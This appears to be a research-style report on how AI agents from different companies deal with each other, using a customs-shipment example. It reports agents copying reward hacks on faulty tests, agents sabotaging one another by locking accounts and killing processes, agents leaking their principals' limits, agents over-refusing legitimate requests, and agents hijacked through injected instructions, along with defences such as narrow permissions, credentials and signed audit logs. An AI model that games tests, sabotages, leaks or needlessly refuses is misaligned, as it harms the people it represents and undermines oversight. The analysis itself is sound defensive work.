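The approval made two models more compliant, had almost no effect on one, and made Claude more cautious. The wording of the task had a more consistent effect. Compliance rose in the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models when the researchers replaced an openly harmful request with a bland operational one, such as "validate Stripe credential mount" instead of a request to print a secret payment key. These were small or ageing models, and the judges agreed only moderately, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the percentages.

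Whether a model follows an instruction also depends on how the instruction arrives, and the effect varies by model. In *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), gpt-oss-120B followed an instruction 47% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 12% of the time when it was in chat. GLM 4.5 Air followed it less often in the tool description (35%) than in chat (55%). Much of gpt-oss-120B's gap disappeared when the researchers gave the model matching abilities in both settings. Status can also affect compliance. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents cast in a lower-status role complied more with unsafe requests from a higher-status agent.

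Current evidence does not support a general rule that agents trust each other more than they trust people. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the claim of approval was in the executing agent's own system prompt. The supplier's template in the customs firm's agent contains a similar instruction, to accept codes from registered trade clients without question. Some of the trust a counterparty exploits may therefore have come from the receiving side.

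### Cheating that spreads without an order

An agent can also follow the example of another agent that has asked it for nothing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to get past the test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

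When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Vaid's variations suggest that the agents treated acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. A message from the cheating agent recommending its method made almost no difference: 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the agents that then saw them still cheated. The cheat also gave them working code,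 which honest teammates could not provide.

Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Opus copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

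These agents all worked on one team, so applying the result across companies is partly guesswork. Suppose the customs firm's agent can consult past declarations, and one lists electric lanterns as ornaments, with a note that the authority accepted it. The agent might follow that example without instructions from anyone. An investigator who had all three companies' prompts would still need to know which old records the agent had read.

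### What the customs firm can do by itself

The customs firm cannot rewrite the broker's prompt, but it controls what its own agent accepts and can do. It could, for example, refuse free text and accept only a form with fields for the code, weight, value and country of origin, which conventional software checks before the model sees it. The form would have no field for a stray order to charge another account, but it could still contain a wrong code. It would also exclude remarks that might help, such as a note that the lanterns contain bulbs, and the firm presumably bought an agent to handle jobs that do not fit on a form.

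Another option is to treat outside text as data, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules already do by default. A label alone has little effect. When Vaid added a header stating that the team record was for information only, cheating by GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 80%. Changing the agent's own instructions had more effect in the study by Liu and colleagues, where replacing the claim of approval with an order to evaluate each task independently sharply reduced compliance. The customs firm could make a similar change, if its supplier allowed it. But the agent cannot ignore outside text altogether, because the broker's message specifies what to file.

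Unit 42 recommends a related check, in which software compares each incoming instruction with the original task and ends the session if the two diverge. That might have stopped the unwanted share purchase, but it would not have stopped the lantern declaration, because the declaration was the original task.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of the model's judgement. The firm could let its agent file only for named clients and below a certain value, with no access to payments or to other clients' records. It could also start a new session for each job. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the next problem in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. These limits reduce the damage a confused deputy can do, but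 an agent allowed to file declarations can still file a false one.

The remaining defence is human approval for high-stakes steps. Unit 42 considers this the most effective defence if the approval request appears in a separate channel that the model cannot influence. However, *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined agents that load add-on packages of instructions and found that 31 of the 89 vulnerabilities covered by an approval step remained exploitable. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) also describes users who see so many approval prompts that they click "agree" out of habit.

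A clerk at the customs firm who approves 200 declarations a day will probably not question the one for lanterns. But if the firm sent the clerk only declarations with two plausible codes that carried different duties, the clerk might ask the retailer whether the lanterns had bulbs. Of the firm's options, this has the best chance of preventing the fine, but it needs software that can recognise an ambiguous product and takes some of the time the firm was using an agent to save.

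### Dishonest senders and badly written prompts

Even if the clerk catches the wrong code, the customs firm still does not know what sort of client it has. The broker may have set out to evade duty, or it may have written a careless line about low duty that its agent applied too widely. The retailer may have supplied the code, or someone may have hijacked the broker's agent through a document it read. The firm could receive the same message each time, and it cannot see the text that would distinguish these cases. Tomašev and colleagues made this point about work returned by a remote agent, but it applies equally to instructions an agent receives.

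Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to guess at each other's goals. The researchers told three copies of the same model to move one program to a new programming language, but gave each copy a different language. None initially knew about the others. Although no prompt was hostile, the agents in every model tested soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, locking accounts and killing each other's processes. Some groups ended the conflict by telling each other their goals and recognising that their instructions clashed, and with the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Sharing goals is harder when companies keep their prompts secret, and a dishonest agent can also claim innocent goals.

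More capable models may be better at noticing false information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that rate was raised, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The customs firm has only one broker's report about one container, with no other report to compare it against.

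The firm could instead look for a pattern. If the broker had sent 300 ambiguous products over a year and chosen the cheaper code for 290 of them, the firm would have good reason to think something in the broker's system favoured low duty. Fraud and a careless sentence in its prompt would both produce that pattern, but the firm would want to drop a fraudulent client and perhaps report it, while an honest one could fix the sentence in a minute. The firm can telephone and ask, but it has to rely on the broker to read out the right line.

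## What secret instructions do in bargaining and advice

Before the broker's agent can book a ship, the retailer and the broker have to agree on the broker's fee. Suppose the retailer has prompted its agent to pay up to £300, and the broker has prompted its agent to accept £200 or more. Any fee between £200 and £300 would suit both companies, but each would do better if it knew the other's limit and kept its own secret. This case involves no attack, and each agent serves its own principal. Economists studied this kind of bargaining between human agents, such as managers, lawyers and sales staff, long before language models existed.

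### When it pays to show an agent's instructions

Most negotiators hide their instructions, but Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why showing them can help. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has little reason to believe that $16,000 is a final offer. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the seller has to take that price or lose the sale. This works only if the seller can see the limit and can see that nobody can change it in time. Otherwise the buyer has made what Schelling called "a needless surrender of flexibility".

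In a simple example, companies A and B sell the same product through agents and have no costs. The price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, so if A sells *a* units and B sells *b*, A earns *a*(12 − *a* − *b*). A's best quantity is (12 − *b*)/2, and B's is (12 − *a*)/2. If neither company can see what the other has told its agent, each has to work out what the other will probably do. The only stable result is for both to sell 4 units, because neither can then earn more by changing its quantity alone. The price is 4, and each company earns 16.

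Now suppose A can prove that its agent has orders to sell 6 units whatever happens. B's best reply is to sell 3. The price falls to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. No other fixed quantity would earn A more, because if A commits to selling *a* units and B replies as well as it can, A earns *a*(12 − *a*)/2, which is highest when *a* is 6.

The same order does not help A if it is secret. B would go on selling 4, the price would fall to 2, and A would earn 12, less than it earned without the order. A could announce the order without proving it, but B would have good reason to doubt A, because if B believed the announcement and cut its sales to 3, A would earn most by breaking its word and selling 4.5.

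| Situation | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give secret instructions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A proves an order to sell 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A gives the same order in secret | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| A announces the order, B believes it, A breaks it | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| Both have fixed orders to sell 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both have fixed orders to sell 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

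A company can therefore commit itself through an instruction it can prove, but not through a secret one, so a technical method for proving prompts would favour some bargaining companies over others. In the example, A gains 2 by using it and B loses 7. A has this advantage only if it moves first or is the only one with the means of proof. If both companies had to fix their orders at the same moment, each would again choose the best reply to the other, and they would return to 4 units each. If both ordered 6 in the hope of being first, they would earn nothing.

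Real companies seldom fix a quantity in advance, because they don't know what demand will be. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models owners who instead reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with each manager knowing the other's contract. When the companies compete on quantity, each owner pays extra for sales so that the rival's manager will cut output. When they compete on price, the owners pay their managers to keep sales low, which encourages everyone to charge more. (A sales bonus would do nothing in the example above, since revenue and profit are the same when there are no costs.) An owner who used a system prompt to instruct an agent to win market share could get the same effect as a sales bonus, but only if the other side knew about the instruction. Fershtman and Judd expected managers to learn each other's incentives through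 repeated dealings. That is less likely with AI agents, whose owners can rewrite a prompt between deals.

*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) found that owners rarely chose the sales bonus when people played this game in a laboratory. Their choice was sensible, because the managers did not respond to unequal contracts as the theory predicts. A company would similarly gain from proving its prompt's contents to another company's agent only if that agent adjusted its behaviour in response.

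Openness between sellers can also hurt their customers. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can produce any outcome in which neither player could gain without the other losing. For A and B, one such outcome is for each to sell 3 units. Each then earns 18, and customers pay 6 per unit instead of the 4 they paid when the instructions were secret. Rival sellers whose agents could read each other's prompts might find it easier to keep prices high.

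### When a secret instruction still commits

Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that outsiders will not treat an agent as bound by a contract they cannot see if two conditions hold: everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The other side then assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for its principal, so hiring the agent changes nothing. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal wrote only to motivate its agent or to share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, rivals can guess, without reading the contract, that a salesperson on commission will push hard for a sale.

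An AI agent earns no wage, but training gives it habits that the organisation deploying it cannot easily remove. If everyone knew that a model never improved its second offer, a company using that model might get some of the benefit of a commitment without proving what was in its prompt. This goes beyond what Katz considered, and it would work only if the other side knew which model it was dealing with.

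Secret instructions can also matter when one side moves first. In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) analysed a game in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. Now suppose the responder can hire an agent on a secret contract that rewards it for refusing $1. The proposer can see that there is an agent but cannot read the contract. Offering $1 earns the proposer $5 if the agent accepts and nothing if it refuses, while offering $5 earns a certain $1. The proposer should therefore offer $5 if the chance that the contract rewards refusal is at least four in five.

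Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who sees that the responder has hired an agent should expect a tough contract, because nobody would pay an agent merely to accept an offer they could have accepted themselves. But their game also has an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody and takes the $1, and they need an extra assumption about reasonable beliefs to rule it out.

The argument is weaker for AI agents. Companies use them to save labour, so using one reveals little about its instructions. The argument also requires that the responder cannot change the contract after seeing the offer. Once offered $1, the responder would rather take it than get nothing, so a proposer who expects the contract to change will offer $1. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) shows that contracts lose their strategic effect if the parties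 can renegotiate them without friction, though some effect can survive if one party to the contract cannot observe the other side's move. A company that can edit its agent's prompt in a minute faces very little friction. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) adds that the benefit of hidden delegation depends on whether the same parties meet again and on the chance that someone will observe the instructions.

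People have also not behaved as Koçkesen and Ok recommend. In an experiment with a similar game, *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that responders who used an agent on terms the proposers could not see got a smaller share, because proposers thought the agent would be more willing to accept a tough offer. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports a game in which proposers could say that a third party had made the decision, and responders could not check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and blamed the third party. An agent's claim that its instructions forbid a higher price deserves caution for the same reason.

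In the fee negotiation, then, the retailer's secret prompt is unlikely to force the broker to accept less. It mainly keeps the broker from learning about the £300.

### Agents that give away their principal's limit

That protection depends on the retailer's agent, which has the limit in its prompt and could reveal it to the broker. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how often language models reveal such limits, using a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The benchmark contains 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales, and the other side uses seven tactics in each. The tested model acts for a simulated person, and its prompt gives a limit it must never go beyond, a better figure at which it may accept without asking, and some private facts. A fixed program controls the other side's offers. If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers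 exactly that amount and does not change its offer again.

Liu scored each deal from 0, for one at the person's limit, to 1, for the best that a faithful agent could have achieved. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the limit, with no other change, lowered its average to 0.00. This was a deliberate worst case, since language models on the other side often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. In a related test with two language models, adding such a sentence to the agent's first message lowered its score by about 0.3 points. That figure covers only negotiations where both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already revealed the limit by itself.

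Across 17 open-weight models, agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. All but one model revealed it more often than they broke it. In one case, a telecoms company's agent offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent threatened to complain to the regulator unless it got at least $145, which was the customer's limit, and the customer received $145.

Of the 13,755 agreements, 48% breached at least one duty to the person the agent represented. The breaches included agreeing to terms beyond the limit, acting without a required approval and revealing confidential information. The most faithful model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of episodes, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models and ran most of those tested with their reasoning switched off, so companies using the best current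 agents may see fewer leaks. But because so many agreements involved breaches, a signed deal is poor evidence that an agent represented its principal well.

Telling an agent to keep secrets also has a drawback. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) built PrincipalBench, 75 conversations in which an agent deals with its principal in one channel and another party in a second. The other party asks for private facts, applies pressure or invents deadlines. An agent fails if it leaks these facts, gives in or hints at its principal's weakness, for instance by remarking that the seller seems "pretty motivated". It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from its principal.

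On the 36 core items, nine of the 13 models tested did harm in at most 19.5% of runs, and three did so in 53.6% to 75.3%. These three leaked in only 3% of runs, but in 67% they failed to do something they should have done. For example, a model might refuse to summarise its principal's own notes because they were confidential. Li and Shi tried a set of loyalty rules in the prompt and several kinds of training, and found that each method reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Liu saw the same trade-off after giving those loyalty rules to one model. Breaches became rarer, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

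### Poor representation that the client does not notice

An agent can keep its limit secret and still serve its principal badly. In *Echoing*, a study from the software company Salesforce, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with private goals. Most involved a customer's agent and a seller's agent discussing a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. In some conversations, an agent began to speak or decide as if it represented the other side. For example, a customer's agent might start proposing packages as a hotel's sales agent would, and the hotel's agent would accept.

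The rate of this "echoing" ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting, and it was more common in customers' agents than in sellers'. It usually began after seven or more turns. Models that reasoned before answering did it in 32.8% of conversations on average, and more reasoning did not help. Telling the agent in its prompt that it represented only the customer reduced echoing but did not end it. Making agents reply in a fixed structure brought the rate down to 9%. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which conversations contained echoing and agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of the cases they checked. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may have changed. The more lasting lesson may be that a company that counted only completed deals would have missed the problem, since 93% of all the conversations ended in one.

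People may not notice even when they look at the results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted and turned the answers into a system prompt. The agents then traded without further contact with the people they represented. The company ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead.

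For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

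Instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic found no significant effect after controlling for those prices, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. The pilot was small and its participants were colleagues, who may have had little wish to exploit each other, but it suggests that the prices in a prompt and the choice of model can matter more than an instruction to bargain aggressively.

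These results matter for accountability because a bad deal has many possible causes. If the retailer paid £300 for a service that the broker would have sold for £200, the broker's prompt may not be the cause. The retailer's own agent may have revealed the limit, drifted into the broker's role, or been the weaker negotiator. The retailer can look for the first two causes in its own copy of the exchange, but that copy would not show whether a preference affected which options the broker's agent considered before it replied.

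### Hidden commissions in advice

Once the two companies have agreed on a fee, the retailer stops bargaining with the broker and starts to rely on it. Suppose two carriers are equally fast and reliable. One charges £2,400 for the container and pays the broker nothing, while the other charges £2,500 and pays the broker £150. The broker's agent books the second because of the instruction to favour carriers that pay commission. The broker gains £150, and the retailer pays £100 more than it needed to, which adds up to £2,000 a year if it ships 20 containers.

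In the example of the two sellers, Company B knew that A's agent was working for A and chose its own quantity with that in mind. Here, by contrast, the commission makes money because the retailer has not allowed for it. If the retailer knew about the commission, it could ask for another quote, demand part of the £150 or find a different broker. It could do any of these without knowing which carriers pay or how much.

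The hidden prompt also makes this bias easy to carry out. A clerk told to book the more expensive carrier every day might object or tell a client. An instruction in a system prompt applies to every client at once, and the broker can remove it before an audit and restore it afterwards.

Research on whether agents resist biased information addresses only part of this problem. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 10,298 test and training samples covering two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent gives away private information, as when GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. To test for such leaks, another model that has not seen the private record tries to reconstruct it from the agent's reply. In the second kind of failure, an agent gives worse advice because somebody has added misleading material to what it reads. GPT-5.5 changed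 its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about how much cash the users needed.

Training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in small models with eight billion parameters, and raised the accuracy of their decisions by up to 29 points. But the misleading material in these tests came from outside, whereas the preference for commission is in the agent's own system prompt. A model that is good at following authorised instructions and ignoring all others might apply that preference more reliably. *Loyal Agents* does not test an adviser whose deploying organisation has told it to favour a seller. *Project Deal* gives an indirect reason to doubt that clients would notice, since its participants missed a disadvantage even after seeing all four sets of results, and the retailer sees only one booking.

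### Separating legitimate from harmful secrecy

Wanting to keep an instruction secret does not show that it is harmful, because both a reserve price and a hidden commission lose some of their value when the other side learns about them. A more useful test is whether the other party would act differently if it knew that the prompt contained an instruction of this kind, but not its details. The broker would learn nothing from confirmation that the retailer's agent has a maximum price, since every seller assumes that a buyer has one. But if the retailer learned that the broker's agent favours carriers that pay commission, it would have a reason to compare prices.

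The test makes sense when one party relies on the other for advice or facts, but it would be too broad if it applied to open opponents. A buyer would like to know that a seller's agent has orders to hold out for more whenever the buyer mentions a deadline, but the buyer already knows that the agent is working against it on price, and can keep the deadline to itself. The test also depends on what the relying party already expects. An importer with twenty years' experience may assume that brokers earn commissions, while a first-time importer may think that the fee is the broker's only income. The broker could remove the doubt with one sentence about commissions in its first message, and still keep its rates and list of carriers secret.

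Secrecy is also different from lying. Liu treats confidentiality and candour as separate duties, so an agent should protect its principal's limit but should not make false factual claims on the principal's behalf. The retailer's agent can decline to name its maximum, but it makes a false statement if it writes that it has no authority to pay more than £250 when its prompt allows £300.

Schelling distinguished deception about facts, such as lying about one's income, from tactical deception, in which a buyer says he is resolved not to go above a certain figure. When the buyer is human, it is hard to prove afterwards that he had no such resolve, and he may not know himself. An AI agent's limit is usually written down, so anyone who later obtains the right version of the prompt can compare it with what the agent wrote and may be able to show that the agent's claim was false.

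By this test, the broker's preference for carriers that pay commission is harmful secrecy, because the retailer is relying on the broker to choose a carrier and would act differently if it knew. This is true even though each carrier on the list is competent and the booking went smoothly. It would not be harmful secrecy if the broker had presented itself from the start as a sales agent for those carriers.

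The line about customs codes is less obvious, because any saving in duty goes to the retailer, not the broker. But the retailer may also have to bear the fine, and if it had known that the broker's agent would pick the cheaper code in doubtful cases, it could have mentioned that the lanterns contained bulbs. The customs firm would also have had reason to check the goods if it had known. The broker could have alerted the firm without revealing its prompt, by having its agent note in the filing request that two codes seemed possible and that it had chosen the one with the lower duty.

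## Tracing an action through several organisations: credentials and records

Suppose the broker's agent asks the customs firm's agent to file the declaration for the lanterns and charge the duty to the retailer. Before filing, the customs firm needs credentials to check whether the retailer allowed this. After the fine, it needs logs to show what the broker's agent asked it to do. Engineers have made good progress on both, but their designs mostly leave out the system prompt, which in this case holds the instruction that matters most.

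### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed digital document that allows an agent to act for somebody else within stated limits. It should establish which agent is acting, what that agent may do, who gave it the authority, and which principal it ultimately acts for. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The lantern shipment might need a chain of three credentials:

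| Hop | Signer | Recipient | Permission | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retailer | Retailer's agent | Arrange transport and customs for 400 cartons of lanterns | £4,000 | 30 June |
| 2 | Retailer's agent | Broker's agent | The same | £3,500 | 20 June |
| 3 | Broker's agent | Customs firm's agent | File one declaration and pay the duty | £600 | 15 June |

The retailer remains the principal throughout. Under a rule called attenuation, each hop may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of actions allowed at the three hops, then *A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁.

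The customs firm's software can check the whole chain. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for such credentials, the check starts at the last hop and works back to the first. At each hop, the software verifies the signature, compares the limits with those of the previous hop, and checks whether the credential has been revoked. It then verifies the signature on the retailer's original grant. If any of these checks fails, the whole chain is invalid. If the broker's agent had written £5,000 into the third credential, the software would reject it as malformed, even if the broker had an honest reason for the change.

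*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that authority cannot grow along a chain of this kind. Each hop can only narrow the authority it receives, so every hop stays within the limits of the original grant. A hop may also add obligations, such as asking a person before paying, but may not remove any. The paper cites tests of such checks on A2A over 5,400 generated chains, in which the checks took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop.

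The proof depends on conditions that are harder to meet than the arithmetic suggests. Whoever checks a credential must be able to interpret its limits, not just a label such as "customs access". Separate delegates must also not spend the same money. Suppose the broker's agent authorises a carrier's agent to spend £3,300 and the customs firm's agent to spend £600. Each amount is below the broker's limit of £3,500, but together they total £3,900. Neither recipient can tell this from its own credential, so somebody has to keep a running total and reserve each amount before anyone spends it.

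### Why ordinary access tokens fall short between companies

Companies already use access tokens to let one program act for another. Under OAuth Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020, a program can swap one token for another that records on whose behalf it is acting. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) points out that an outside company cannot verify from such tokens that authority narrowed at every hop, or be sure that the principal stayed the same along the chain. These gaps matter less inside one company, where the server that issues the tokens can enforce both rules. But the customs firm may have no connection with the retailer's server and no reason to trust the broker's. Some newer proposals would let it check for itself. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares five of them and finds that two go furthest, because they build the narrowing of authority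 into the credential itself rather than relying only on a check when somebody uses it.

Reece's document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which sets out a problem and ten requirements but does not propose a solution. An IETF working group adopted a separate draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and has since replaced it with a successor called AIMS.

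Reece wants a company to verify authority from a firm with which it has no agreement, without contacting that firm at the time. If the customs firm had to call the retailer's server about every request, its work would slow down, and would stop whenever that server failed. The retailer would also learn each time somebody used its authority. But offline checking makes it harder to cancel authority quickly. If the retailer withdraws the broker's permission at noon, the customs firm may still be using that morning's list of cancelled credentials. Reece proposes setting a maximum age for the list and refusing requests when the list is older than that.

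Reid and colleagues give an example of an agent acting on outdated authority. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during a several-day negotiation, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by having the agent check again before committing. Once the deal is done, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

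The customs firm must also know that a public key belongs to the retailer. Software can deliver the key automatically, but somebody has to connect it to the actual company at first contact. Reece accepts that no protocol can remove this step, but the firms need to take it only once because signed records can link later keys to the first.

An agent's permission to do a type of job is also separate from its principal's right to the thing affected. The customs firm's agent may be allowed to charge duty to clients' accounts, but that does not mean it may charge duty on the lanterns to any client's account. If its software checks only the agent's permission, the broker's agent could turn it into a confused deputy. If the agent instead inherits all of the retailer's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gets them too. Reece therefore requires checks of both the agent's permission and the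 principal's right, with the principal's identity protected from changes by agents in the middle.

### Approving one exact purchase

A signed purchase mandate covers one transaction, unlike a standing credential, which allows any action within its limits. The principal signs the details, such as the goods, price and seller, and the other side checks that the order matches them. Reece sets a similar requirement for any action that needs a person's decision at the moment of execution. The approval must cover the exact action, including its arguments, its target and the principal, and can authorise it only once. Agents further along the chain may tighten the approval requirement but may not drop it. A refused attempt must not use up the approval, or an attacker could submit near matches to force a person to approve the same action repeatedly.

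In the lantern case, the benefit would have depended on what the mandate covered. If it included the customs code and its description, the retailer's import manager might have seen the word "ornaments" and pointed out that the lanterns contained bulbs. If it covered only the amount, the broker's agent could have used any code with a duty below £600.

Even an exact approval proves only which details the system tied to the signature, not that the manager read or understood them. Two independent teams told Reece that they had met much of this requirement, but neither could yet fully pass the demand for approval along a delegation chain.

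### Tests with agents under an attacker's control

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested whether credentials can limit what an agent can do after an attacker takes it over. They assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes, so software outside the model has to decide whether to allow each action.

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a system that followed common practice, in which all the agents share one broad token and the model itself determines which actions it may take. It failed against a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquired extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They also checked four widely used frameworks and standards against eight security requirements, including attenuation and a complete audit trail. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them. MCP's authorisation rules met some, at least in part,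 but did not cover attenuation between agents. The researchers ran only LangGraph and based the other results on code or the published specification.

They then put a gatekeeper program between the agents and their tools. It gave each agent a short-lived token limited to its task and tied to its identity. The gatekeeper stopped all four attacks, withstood 11 attempts to break its design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it had the shared token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds. As the researchers had expected, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

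Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they tested their own unreleased code without a live model. The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 follows largely from the design, since a token for one or two actions permits only one or two. The tests are good evidence that strict limits can be enforced with little overhead, but weaker evidence about work between companies, because a single gatekeeper issued and checked every token using its own secret key. The retailer, the broker and the customs firm would have to agree on who ran the gatekeeper, or use signatures that each could check separately.

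### What a valid credential leaves open

The lantern declaration would have passed all of these checks. The retailer had authorised the broker to arrange customs, the broker had authorised the customs firm to file one declaration, and the duty was below £600. Reece states that such mechanisms limit what an agent may do but do not prevent it from misusing authority it legitimately holds.

A credential may not even show which authority an agent used. If the broker's agent also had the retailer's password for a customs website, it could file there without using the delegation. A valid credential would then prove that the delegation existed, but not that the agent filed under it. Reece assumes that the agent has no such alternative and leaves the companies to ensure this.

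*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a cloud provider that receives an authenticated request from a customer's agent to renew a service. The provider cannot see the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent, and it does not know whether a tool or a retrieved document changed the task. A delegation credential would show the limits, but not the original instruction or the history of changes to the task. The customs firm lacks the same information. It can prove that it had permission to file, but the credential does not record why the broker's agent asked for that code.

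### What an audit needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with a policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing and judging what happened from that evidence. A broker that promises in its contract to answer for every mistake is still not accountable in this sense if nobody can identify the mistakes from its records.

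Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each of which an audit needs before it can reach a defensible verdict.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the lantern records would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The declaration, with the code and value on it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, retries and any human approval |
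| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action complied? | Every fact on which the rule about codes depends |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The link from the declaration back to the broker and the retailer |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | That nobody has altered the entries |

They grade integrity on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text does. Editing an old entry therefore breaks the links that follow it. At level 3, the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

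Nian and colleagues used a scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects to show that current practice falls short. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. These faults are reasonable evidence of poor auditability, since an attacker who can control a tool can probably also corrupt the record of its use. But the evidence is indirect, because a project could fix all its faults and still keep useless logs.

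The researchers' evidence on delay is more direct. A program that intercepted each tool call, applied a policy and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes one second or more to respond, so Level 3 records added little delay in this test. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and part of the chain behind it, and the full chain matters most when an action passes between companies. The researchers built all the tools behind these results, studied only open-source projects, and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

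### Three logs and one rule

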